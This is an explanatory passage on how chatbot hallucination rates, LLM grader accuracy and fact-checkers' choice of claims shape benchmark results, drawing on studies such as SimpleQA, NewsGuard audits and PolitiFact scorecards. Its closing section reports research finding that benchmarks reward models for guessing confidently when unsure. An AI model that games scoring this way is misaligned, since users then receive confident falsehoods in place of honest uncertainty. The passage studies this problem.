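This gives 52.7% for Claude, but only 41.1% of its answers contained a false claim. The actual figure is lower than the calculated one for all four models. The most likely explanation is that errors cluster in the same answers. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. About 40 answers will contain a false claim if the errors fall at random, but only ten will if each affected answer contains five.

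Zhao and colleagues found little sign that one error leads to another in biographies by GPT-4o. After a false claim, the next claim was only slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect then disappeared. When they made a fact in the first sentence false, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. A more likely reason for errors to cluster is that some questions are much harder than others, so a few answers contain several errors and many contain none.

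Clustering may not explain the whole gap. Answers vary in length, which also makes the real figure lower than the one the formula gives. NewsBench also averages the false-claim rates of individual answers, so one error in a three-claim answer raises the average ten times as much as one error in a thirty-claim answer.

Grok's answers were longer than Claude's, which gave them more chances to contain an error. But the formula accounts for average length and still gives Claude slightly more flawed answers than Grok. So Claude's errors were probably more concentrated in particular answers, or more common in short ones.

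The false-claim rate matters more to someone who wants a single fact from a chatbot, while someone who plans to forward the whole answer should care about the share of answers with at least one false claim, which rises quickly with answer length. At ChatGPT's false-claim rate of 0.85%, a report with 100 claims would have a 57% chance of containing at least one false claim if errors were independent.

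OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5 both per claim and per answer. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the system card, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's "thinking" version were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. The share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8%, compared with 22.0% for o3. The improvement is 65% by the first measure and 78% by the second. Only the first measure counts minor errors, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between 65% and 78% comes from counting answers instead of claims and how much from leaving out minor errors.

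### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe how a grader goes wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing that, for error rates, becomes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

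Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it checks 10,000 claims from each of two chatbots:

| True error rate | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 5.8% |
| 3% | 240 of 300 | 485 of 9,700 | 7.3% |

The second chatbot makes three times as many errors, but its observed error rate is only about a quarter higher. For both chatbots, most of the flagged claims are true, because when errors are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of true claims can produce more false alarms than real errors.

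Researchers who know the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the 1% and 3% exactly, but small mistakes in the specificity make the result unreliable. If researchers believed the specificity was 96% when it was really 95%, they would put the first chatbot's error rate at 2.3%. If they believed it was 94%, they would get a negative error rate. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within half a point, they would need about 7,300 true claims with human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled answers narrow the result to a ten-point range, which is too wide to distinguish 1% from 3%.

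NewsBench's published scores imply that its grader had a sensitivity of roughly 77% and a specificity of roughly 73% on the test set. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag more than a quarter of true claims, yet on average it flagged under 5% of the claims in each chatbot's answers. The grader must have been far more accurate on ordinary true claims than on those in the test set, which were presumably harder. Using the test-set figures to correct the four chatbots' rates would give negative numbers.

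The correction also assumes that the grader judges every chatbot equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems. Fiedler measured grader quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler applied one correction to both models in such a case, the result confidently favoured the wrong model. Correcting each model separately avoids this but requires human labels for every model compared.

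Researchers also have to measure the grader's accuracy in the same unit as the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, had an estimate of how many kinds of defect its grader caught, but not of how many individual faulty turns it caught, which the correction requires. The correction could therefore give only a rough order of magnitude. In one batch, the grader reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover such missed defects, because the formula turns an observed rate of zero into zero or less.

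All these corrections assume that the human labels are right, so the corrected rate will reproduce any errors in them, such as those the audits found in other benchmarks. Researchers can instead plant errors, so that they know where the errors are without asking annotators. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took correct answers to 100 questions and had a language model write four increasingly wrong versions of each. For example, the mildest change to an answer about American independence moved the Declaration from July 4 to August 5. A good grader should give each version a lower score than the one before.

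The graders mostly ranked the versions in the right order. Splitting answers into claims and comparing them with a reference answer worked better than asking a language model for an overall judgement. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. A wrong date for the Declaration of Independence, for example, is much more obvious than a real statistic about wholesale prices misapplied to household bills.

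### Testing models on PolitiFact's verdicts

Researchers can also test a model as a grader by giving it claims that journalists have already rated. PolitiFact tried this in 2023 with 40 claims, and ChatGPT gave the same rating on half of them (Abels, 2023, *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*). Some of the disagreements were about interpretation. One claim was that George Washington had ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly True" because he had ordered an older form of inoculation, while ChatGPT rated it "False" because vaccines didn't exist yet.

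*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger, Stanford-led test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models were given about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they didn't have enough information.

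Without help, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's search-enabled models did worse than their ordinary versions and almost never cited a source.

The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave the models those that best matched each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best result rose from 0.27 to 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reason well enough about evidence but mainly lack access to the right information.

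The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating. That skill is useful for a chatbot that answers questions about old rumours, but it doesn't test whether the model can judge evidence. Removing the verdicts would have made a better test, although the articles' wording might still have revealed many of them.

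Web search had a similar problem. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, but a grader that checks a chatbot's new claims usually won't find an existing fact-check to copy. To avoid this problem, Niwa and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites from their searches.

The low scores without help are also hard to interpret. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and many of the claims concern recent events or obscure remarks that a model can't be expected to have learned. The six ratings make interpretation harder because professional fact-checkers often disagree about neighbouring ones, and macro-F1 treats a near miss like any other error.

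### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Many AI researchers have assumed that a system can't agree with people more often than people agree with one another. On that assumption, no grader could do much better than the experts behind NewsBench, whose alpha was only 0.39.

An example shows why this is wrong. Suppose two annotators each judge 80% of claims correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of the claims. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 80% of the time, which is more often than they agree with each other, but it would still appear to be wrong about one claim in five.

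Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this with simulations. They trained a simple model on labels from two artificial annotators with the same general tendencies but a lot of random variation. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35, because the model had learned what they had in common and ignored the noise. The model's kappa could still be higher than the annotators' when one annotator was generally stricter than the other, but it was lower when their decisions depended heavily on information that the model didn't have.

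Agreement can also make a grader look more accurate than it is, if the grader shares the annotators' mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers can observe how often annotators agree but not how often they are right. OpenAI's grader and its human checkers agreed 75% of the time, which could mean that the grader was always right and the people were wrong a quarter of the time, or the reverse. Similarly, Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers in Renault and colleagues' project does not show that Grok was as accurate as they were.

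For a claim about, say, who directed a film, a grader can be more accurate than the people who labelled the test, and researchers can show this by checking better evidence. For claims like the one about the Security Council, more searching might produce a fuller list of governments that have complained, but it won't settle how openly a government must complain to count, or how many governments are enough for "most states". A grader can apply the same threshold to every chatbot, which makes the comparison fairer, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one would raise all four of NewsBench's error rates.

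## Which claims fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers judge only a tiny share of what politicians and social media users say, usually claims that look wrong, whereas an automated grader judges every claim that software extracts from a chatbot's answer. Fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore a poor guide to how often people say false things. Their choices also affect any AI benchmark that takes its claims from published fact-checks.

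### What makes a claim worth checking

Check-worthiness is the judgement that a claim deserves checking. PolitiFact's staff decide by asking five questions, which Adair listed in 2013:

- Does the statement rest on a fact that someone can verify?
- Does it leave an impression that may be misleading?
- Is it significant, and not just a slip of the tongue?
- Are other people likely to repeat it?
- Would a typical person wonder whether it is true?

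The second question in a later version, PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, is whether the statement seems misleading or sounds wrong. PolitiFact also says that it tries to check both parties but doesn't keep count, and that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements.

According to *Our Methodology*, writers at Check Your Fact, another American outlet, similarly look for verifiable claims that are timely and "extremely misleading or surprising", and avoid claims with ambiguous wording.

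These rules make sense for a newsroom because fact-checkers publish too few checks to use many of them on statements that nobody doubts.

Some outlets rely less on their own suspicions. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) compares the published rules of several outlets. Snopes follows its readers' searches and questions, and tries not to judge for itself whether a claim is important. Full Fact looks for topics of national interest where reference sources exist and its staff have expertise. Allein and Moens argue that check-worthiness shouldn't depend on whether somebody already suspects that a claim is false.

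Outlets also choose different claims from the same speech. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) uses transcripts of the three presidential debates and one vice-presidential debate of 2016, and marks which of the 5,415 sentences each of nine news outlets fact-checked. The last column below shows what would happen if each outlet had picked as many sentences as it did, but at random.

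| Outlets that chose the sentence | Sentences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 880 | about 1,460 |
| At least two | 388 | about 190 |
| At least five | 57 | fewer than 1 |
| All nine | 1 | 0 |

The outlets clearly share some sense of which claims matter, since their choices overlap much more than they would by chance. But more than half of the 880 sentences were checked by only one outlet. This is partly because some outlets checked far more sentences than others. NPR checked 371 and *The Washington Post* only 95, so all nine could have agreed on 95 at most.

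Researchers who train software to find check-worthy claims often define them as the claims journalists chose to check. In *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches* (2023), a sentence counts as check-worthy if human fact-checkers checked a claim in it. In the vice-presidential debate, Tim Kaine said that the Clinton Foundation was one of the world's highest-rated charities, and then that it provided AIDS drugs to about 11.5 million people. Only the second sentence is labeled check-worthy, although someone could also look up a charity's ratings.

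Allein and Moens point out another problem with labels taken from FactCheck.org, which rarely publishes checks of claims that turn out to be true. The dataset therefore labels such claims as not check-worthy, even though a fact-checker thought they were worth checking.

### Few true verdicts and little overlap

Fact-checkers' preference for doubtful claims strongly affects what they publish. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 claims that 39 organisations had checked in English between 1995 and 2025. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the claims rated true, partially true, false or misleading were in the "true" category. Adding claims rated "Mostly True" raises this to 11%. Among the 26 organisations that had published at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%.

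The outlets use many different labels, which Altuncu and colleagues had to convert to a common scale. For nearly two fifths of the checks, they relied mainly on a language model that chose the right category 85% of the time in a test. Errors in this conversion probably don't explain the low figure, because the share was 7.6% when Wack and Warren counted only original verdicts that always converted to the same category.

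True verdicts have also become rarer, falling from 13% of the total in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Some of the decline comes from newer organisations joining the field, but the share fell to 7% even among organisations already active by 2018.

Wisconsin Watch is very different from the other outlets. It assigns reporters to answer readers' questions with a yes or no, and 73.7% of its checks in FACTors are in the "true" category. This high share probably reflects how the outlet chooses what to check, rather than how often claims in Wisconsin are true.

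Most checked claims also receive a verdict from only one organisation. Altuncu and colleagues used software to look for claims that more than one organisation had checked. They found 2,977, fewer than 3% of the distinct claims in the collection. The real number is probably higher, because the strict similarity threshold they set to avoid false matches would have missed claims that outlets had worded differently. They also cite a larger collection, in 95 languages, in which about 10% of claims had more than one check.

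A benchmark gold label taken from a fact-check therefore usually reflects one outlet's judgement. The studies of agreement found that another outlet might have chosen a different rating.

### What people ask Grok to check

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often claims that people doubt turn out to be true, so they studied the requests that X users send to Grok, which usually answers within about a minute. They took a 10% random sample of users' replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts.

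They left out deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies. They excluded replies because they planned a comparison with Community Notes, a system in which X users write and rate notes about misleading posts, and those notes rarely cover replies. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. A language model classified the verdict in each of Grok's answers as true, false, mixed or declined. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true.

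The share changed little with other ways of counting. About a quarter of the requests seemed to be jokes, taunts or comments that asked no question, and without them the share was 53.2%. It ranged from 49% for posts about religion and identity to 58% for posts about science and climate. Counting every request separately lowered it to 46.9%, because people asked more often about posts that Grok called false.

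Comparing Grok's 51.4% with the 8% from FACTors exaggerates the gap. The 8% is a share of all verdicts, including partly true ones, while the 51.4% leaves out mixed verdicts. When mixed verdicts are included in the total, Grok judged about 41% of the posts true, which is still about five times the fact-checkers' share.

The larger problem is that these are Grok's verdicts, and nobody checked all the posts independently. A system that guessed at random would call about half of them true, so the result doesn't show that Grok's answers are reliable. The share it rated true could also be too high if Grok tends to accept false posts. Only 30% of the answers named a source or included a link.

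As a partial check, Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to assess a sample of the posts. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, Perplexity's verdicts differed from about 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of Grok's "false" ones. If all of Perplexity's verdicts were correct, the share of true posts, counting each request separately, would rise from 46.9% to 50.2%. But the two models may make some of the same mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger than this change suggests.

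Even so, for the real share to be as low as 8%, at least 84% of the posts Grok called true would have to be false. In Renault and colleagues' project, professional fact-checkers disagreed with Grok-3 only about half that often.

By the time the researchers retrieved the posts in August, 11.5% had disappeared. If people are more likely to delete false posts than true ones, the remaining posts would make the original set look more accurate than it was. The sample also covers only two months on X, and users who question posts in public there may not doubt the same things as other people.

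Community Notes is a closer comparison, because its contributors could write about the same posts. Contributors wrote notes on 15.6% of the posts, and 27.3% of those notes defended the post as not misleading. X displayed none of these, because its software displays only notes that call a post misleading. In 2022, X had temporarily stopped giving ratings-based statuses to notes that defended posts, after seeing that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. On the posts in this study, however, 60.6% of the ratings for defending notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for critical notes.

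Doubt alone therefore seems a weak sign that a claim is false. If PolitiFact asked only whether a typical person would wonder about a statement, it would probably publish many more true verdicts. Wack and Warren's comparison can't show which of the other selection rules accounts for the difference, and fact-checkers cover many claims that never appear on X. But it does show that the mix of published verdicts is a poor estimate of how many of the claims people question are true or false.

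### Why a scorecard is not an error rate

PolitiFact's scorecards show how many times each politician has received each rating. Readers can easily mistake these counts for a measure of how often the politician speaks falsely.

Suppose two senators each make 1,000 checkable statements, 50 of them false. Fact-checkers notice and check 40% of each senator's false statements. They also check 2% of the first senator's true statements but 8% of the second's, because the second is running for president and readers ask about everything.

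| | First senator | Second senator |
|---|---|---|
| False statements made | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| False statements checked | 20 | 20 |
| True statements checked | 19 | 76 |
| False share in speech | 5% | 5% |
| False share on scorecard | 51% | 21% |

The senators are equally truthful, but the first looks more than twice as dishonest. The general relationship is:

false-to-true ratio on the scorecard = false-to-true ratio in speech × (chance of checking a false statement ÷ chance of checking a true one)

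The last factor is 40% ÷ 2%, or 20, for the first senator and 5 for the second. Nobody knows this factor for a real politician, because nobody has a list of all the true statements that fact-checkers passed over.

Checking one politician more often than another doesn't by itself distort the percentages, because doubling the checks of both true and false statements would leave them unchanged. But PolitiFact doesn't increase both equally. Holan explained in 2018 that the staff tend to check more statements by people who make a series of inaccurate ones, and they are presumably looking for more inaccuracies.

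PolitiFact has warned against this misreading. In a *New York Times* article quoted by Econlib (2015), Holan wrote that the ratings are "not intended to be statistically representative but to show trends over time". Even trends are reliable only if the outlet keeps choosing claims in the same way. PolitiFact has not always been so careful. In naming Donald Trump's campaign misstatements the 2015 "Lie of the Year", Holan reported that 76% of the Trump statements PolitiFact had checked were "Mostly False" or worse, and compared this with other politicians' records.

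The *Times* article came with a chart that ranked politicians by their share of bad ratings. Timothy Carney, a columnist at the *Washington Examiner*, called it "selection bias through the roof". Carney was right about the chart but went too far in claiming that fact-checkers have no criteria for choosing claims. They publish their criteria, but the claims chosen this way aren't a representative sample.

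Critics have also accused PolitiFact of choosing claims in a way that hurts Republicans. In Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, the political scientist Eric Ostermeier examined more than 500 PolitiFact stories from January 2010 through January 2011. According to The Nation's *Reality Bites Republicans*, PolitiFact checked similar numbers of statements by officeholders from each party, 191 by Republicans and 179 by Democrats. But about 38% of the Republican statements received one of the two worst ratings, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact was singling out Republican falsehoods.

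The Columbia Journalism Review notes that another political scientist, John Sides, found a similar ratio in 2009 among ratings of claims about health care reform but drew the opposite conclusion, that opponents of the reform had been less honest. The ratings can't settle the argument because a gap between the parties could come from what politicians say, from which statements fact-checkers choose, or from both. MinnPost (2011) pointed out that proving selection bias would require showing that PolitiFact ignored Democratic claims similar to the Republican ones it checked.

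A 2013 count by George Mason University's Center for Media and Public Affairs had the same problem. It covered 100 ratings, and Poynter's *Study* reports that 32% of Republican claims and 11% of Democratic ones were rated "False" or "Pants on Fire". Poynter (2013) tried to reproduce the count and found that some of the ratings weren't of politicians. For example, the center had included the head of the National Rifle Association because it counted groups allied with a party towards that party.

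Gaps in fact-checking sometimes reflect where fact-checkers work and have little to do with politicians or editors' opinions. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *True or false* found that PolitiFact had checked 4,503 Republican statements and 3,146 Democratic ones, largely because its most active partner newsrooms were in Republican-leaning states. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, 25 states had no outlet that regularly checked political claims, and state and local fact-checkers had checked only 19 of the 50 governors even once. A governor may therefore have no bad ratings because there are no fact-checkers nearby.

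A scorecard is still useful as a list of documented falsehoods. Twenty well-supported "False" ratings show that a senator made at least twenty false statements, whatever percentage of the senator's checked claims they make up.

### What benchmarks inherit from published fact-checks

Fact-checks are a good source of test data for AI researchers because the claims are real and professionals have already investigated them. Altuncu and colleagues argue that artificial claims often lack the wording and context of real misinformation. But when researchers use fact-checks, the fact-checkers' decisions about what to check limit which claims the test data can include.

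LIAR is a widely used collection of statements that PolitiFact has rated. Its enlarged version, LIAR2, has about 23,000 statements, each with its speaker, date, rating and PolitiFact's justification for the rating. The usual task is to predict the rating.

A benchmark built from claims that fact-checkers chose to check can contain too few true ones. Unless its builders add more true claims or choose a more even mix, the benchmark will hardly test whether a system accepts true claims.

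This can rank the wrong system first. Suppose one grader flags 90% of false claims but accepts only 70% of true ones, while a second flags 80% of false claims and accepts 99% of true ones. The table compares them on 1,000 claims with the FACTors mix of ratings, counting any claim not rated true as false, and on 1,000 claims from a chatbot whose claims are true 95% of the time.

| | Correct verdicts, 8% of claims true | Correct verdicts, 95% of claims true |
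|---|---|---|
| First grader | 88% | 71% |
| Second grader | 82% | 98% |

The first grader scores higher on the benchmark than the second but would be nearly useless for checking the chatbot, because it would wrongly reject 285 true claims to catch 45 false ones. A system that rejected every claim would score 92% on the first set, higher than either grader.

Benchmarks built from fact-checks also inherit fact-checkers' judgements about which claims are notable and possible to settle. Altuncu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most fact-checking datasets concentrate on clear cases, where the evidence plainly supports or refutes the claim. They add that most datasets also leave out organisations without a rating scale, because those organisations' verdicts are harder to convert into labels. Chatbots make many claims that no journalist would check, such as the opening hours of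 a museum or the side effects of an uncommon drug. A system's accuracy on these claims may differ from its accuracy on politicians' disputed statistics.

LIAR has another weakness. Each entry includes the speaker's scorecard, which shows how often PolitiFact has given that person each rating, so a system can guess "False" for a speaker with many "False" ratings without looking at any evidence. Such guesses may predict PolitiFact's ratings fairly well, since PolitiFact goes back to people who make inaccurate statements. But they would be wrong when an unreliable speaker says something true, and a chatbot's claims don't come with a scorecard.

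Finally, fact-checkers publish their verdicts online. A model may have been trained on PolitiFact's article, and one with web search can find it, as GPT-4o often did in DeVerna and colleagues' test. The headline alone can give away the verdict. FACTors includes the claim that HAARP, a research station in Alaska, caused floods in Spain and New Mexico, and the title of the fact-check begins "No, HAARP can't create floods". Benchmark designers can block fact-checking sites or use claims from after the model's training, but other news sites repeat the verdicts, and newer models may soon be trained on those claims too.

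AVeriTeC takes its claims from 50 organisations, so it depends less than LIAR on any one newsroom's habits, but fact-checkers still chose which claims to investigate and publish. Scoring true and false claims separately would expose the weakness of the first grader in the table above. However, 1,000 claims with the FACTors mix include only 80 true ones, so one mistake among those 80 would change the score on true claims by 1.25 percentage points.

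## How the choice of questions changes a hallucination rate

PolitiFact's scorecards can make politicians look less truthful than they are because its reporters look for doubtful statements to check. Many AI benchmarks have a similar bias because their designers look for questions that chatbots get wrong.

A chatbot's overall error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on different kinds of question. If there are only two kinds, easy and hard, the formula is:

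overall error rate = (share of easy questions × error rate on them) + (share of hard questions × error rate on them)

Suppose 90% of the questions people ask a chatbot are easy, and it gets 1% of those wrong. The other 10% are hard, and it gets 20% of those wrong. Its error rate in everyday use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. On a benchmark made only of the hard questions, its error rate would be 20%, about seven times as high. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how often users get a wrong answer.

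The error rate depends heavily on the share of questions that are hard, which outsiders rarely know. The same chatbot would have an error rate of about 2% if hard questions made up 5% of use, and 4.8% if they made up 20%.

The mix of questions can also change which chatbot ranks first. Suppose a second chatbot gets 3% of the easy questions and 12% of the hard ones wrong. It does better than the first chatbot on the hard benchmark, with an error rate of 12% against 20%, but worse in everyday use, with 3.9% against 2.9%. If one chatbot were better on both kinds of question, it would rank first with any mix, and the choice of questions would affect only the size of its lead.

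A chatbot's overall error rate depends on how much weight each kind of question gets. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which researchers wrote from same-day BBC reports, with equal numbers from six regional services. The chatbots got about 12% of the answers wrong overall, but 21% on questions from BBC Hindi and about 10% on the rest. The 12% figure therefore applies only to someone who asks one in six questions in Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, so a different mix of languages would probably change the error rates more than the ranking.

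### Questions kept because a model failed them

SimpleQA's annotators had to write questions that were difficult for AI, and could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it incorrectly. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that some slightly easier questions would qualify.

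GPT-4o answered 38% of the finished questions correctly. The annotators had discarded every question that all four models answered correctly, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-4o would get most of people's factual questions wrong.

This kind of selection raises error rates, especially for the models used to make it. Suppose two models each fail 100 out of 1,000 questions, and their failures are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first model will score zero and the second will score 90%. The real effect is weaker, because models tend to fail on the same obscure facts and because SimpleQA required only one wrong answer out of four to include a question.

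Wei and colleagues checked for this problem by testing models from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 29% correctly, so the questions were also hard for another company's model. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the selection hurt OpenAI's models in the comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, tried to spread the disadvantage more evenly by testing each candidate question on models from many developers.

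A newer benchmark shows that questions chosen for failure aren't always hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It mostly tests perception and simple reasoning instead of factual knowledge, but the researchers describe their selection in unusual detail:

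1. They tried each new question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.
2. They wrote variants of each question, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it.
3. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded.
4. They removed questions that turned out to be ambiguous or to have a wrong stored answer.

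Still, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the final questions correctly on a single try. One wrong answer in 20 is a low bar for including a question, and most of the models Kelly and colleagues tested came out after they had finished collecting questions. So a reader who knows only that designers chose questions because models failed them can't guess whether the error rate will be 2% or 60%.

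The main ranking includes none of the seven models used to select the questions, which makes it fairer. The questions may still be harder for a model that inherited its weaknesses from one of those seven.

Comparing people with AI is harder. The first two steps keep questions that some models can't answer, and the third keeps questions that people can, so all three favour people. Kelly and colleagues also compared people's results on the 315 candidate questions with models' results on the smaller final set. They warn that this comparison shows only which categories are hardest for each group, not which group is more accurate.

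### Multiplying a benchmark rate by real use

Journalists sometimes take an error rate from selected questions and multiply it by the number of people who use a product. In 2026, the startup Oumi used SimpleQA to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to The Decoder, Oumi ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions for *The New York Times*. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Chandler (2026) reported what the 9% error rate with Gemini 3 would amount to across all of Google's traffic in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*.

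This calculation treats SimpleQA as a random sample of Google searches. The annotators chose questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but this may not inflate the result much, because GPT-4 was answering from memory and AI Overviews can look things up. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and every question has a single answer that doesn't change. Real searches are often vague or about recent events, so they may be harder for a search tool than SimpleQA is. The real number of wrong answers could therefore be higher or lower than the headline suggests.

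Errors in the benchmark could also account for a noticeable part of a 9% error rate, since an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Google said the study had "serious holes".

### Questions built on known falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims that are already spreading online. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each audit uses ten false claims, with three prompts per claim. The "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally. The "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. The "malign" prompt is written to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, for example by requesting a news story that presents the claim as fact.

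NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The error rate for ordinary news questions is probably much lower, because every prompt in NewsGuard's test concerns a false claim and two thirds of the prompts push the chatbot towards repeating it.

NewsGuard's audit of Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, gives separate results for each type of prompt. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, reports these figures for ten claims about the war in Iran:

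| Prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malign | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 30 (50%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The 50% rate gives each type of prompt equal weight. If 90% of the people who asked about these claims did so neutrally, 9% asked leading questions and 1% wanted propaganda, the English rate would be about 15%. This estimate is uncertain because one false answer to ten neutral prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

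NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers critics who call these prompts misleading. It describes them as "a feature, not a bug", because some people come to chatbots with false assumptions and others want to spread propaganda. That is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that each accounts for a third of use. The malign prompts also measure a different problem. Someone who asks for a fake news story and gets one hasn't been misled, although the people who later read it may be. Reporting the results for malign prompts separately, as Blachez did, would be clearer.

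Results looked better in a later experiment that used no malign prompts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The six chatbots they tested debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use.

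Google's objection applies to reading the result as a general error rate. It matters less for NPR's main comparison, between chatbots and search engines given the same questions. The first page of search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. A reader checking a suspicious story can use that comparison even if few other people ask such questions.

Full Fact's trial had an even narrower focus. From February 2026, its reporters asked chatbots about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. The questions were neutral, but the timing put the chatbots at a disadvantage because the fact-check that might have helped them wasn't online yet. Full Fact didn't say how many answers it checked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 major errors it found. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer versions of their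 models, which most people don't use.

### When a false premise changes the ranking

Questions that contain a falsehood can change the ranking of chatbots as well as their error rates. The Stanford researchers rewrote some of their American and Canadian news questions to include one false detail, such as a wrong attribution. The four leading models they tested this way had all scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 answered 70% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%.

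The gap between the best and worst models grew from 8 percentage points on ordinary questions to 51 on questions that contained a mistake. If one question in ten contained such a mistake, those questions alone would put GPT-5 about five points behind Grok 4 overall. That is more than half of the gap on ordinary questions, so even a small share of flawed questions could determine which chatbot ranks first.

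Even within this test, the best chatbot depends on whether a user cares more about having false details pointed out or getting the right facts. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but often still gave a wrong final answer, while Grok 4 pointed out only 59% but often found the right facts anyway.

When chatbots had to write their own answers instead of picking from a list, their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, but their ranking stayed the same. Harder questions change the ranking when the added difficulty affects some models much more than others.

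### Refusals and the denominator

A chatbot can avoid many errors by declining to answer, so researchers have to decide how refusals affect the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

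Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing when unsure. They imagine two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model will score higher on any test that counts only correct answers, although it states more falsehoods.

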